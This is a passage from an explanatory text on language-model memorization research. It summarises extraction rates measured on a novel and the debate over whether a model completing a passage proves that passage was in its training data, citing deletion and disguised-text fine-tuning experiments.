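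Cooper and colleagues measured this effect by running ordinary k-CBS on *The Da Vinci Code*. The 800 continuations for each window reproduced 10.4% of the book exactly and 17.1% within five edits. Exact matches that sampling would be unlikely to produce within 100,000 attempts made up 1.8% of the book, and near matches of this kind made up 2.3%.

Keeping only the most likely continuation for each window removes the need to pick the correct one out of 800, and still gives 6.1% exact coverage and 13.6% near-verbatim coverage. A passage with a low probability under random sampling may therefore still be extractable.

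### The dispute over untrained text

Some researchers doubt that a model's ability to complete a passage proves that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and, using greedy decoding, collected 50-token passages whose second half the models reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

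When the researchers also deleted text that shared shorter runs of tokens with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. They attribute the remaining completions to near-duplicates, short overlaps and predictable patterns such as counting. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that a near-duplicate is effectively training data, so completing it is memorization and not a counterexample.

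The type of passage matters too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same deletion experiment with 1,000 passages and a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the passages the original model completed came from software licences and other boilerplate, which exists in numerous slightly different versions. The completions in both studies were only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum for extraction.

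In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Liu and colleagues took text that a model had never trained on, such as a recent news report, and disguised it by randomly changing capital letters, replacing tokens or cutting it into overlapping pieces. After a short round of fine-tuning on the disguised versions, the model could complete the original text, although the fine-tuning data shared no long run of tokens with it. A search of the training data for exact or nearly exact token sequences could miss the disguised versions.

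The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. In slides for a conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) still calls completion strong evidence that a text was in the training data. The main objection is to defining "in the training data" by overlapping runs of tokens.

Matched controls do not settle that question of definition. In the fine-tuning experiment, the news report would probably score far above other recent reports, and a tester would correctly conclude that its content had reached the model through training. But the tester could not tell from the score whether the model had trained on the original report, a disguised copy or quotations elsewhere. Proving that a developer used a particular copy requires other evidence, such as the training data.
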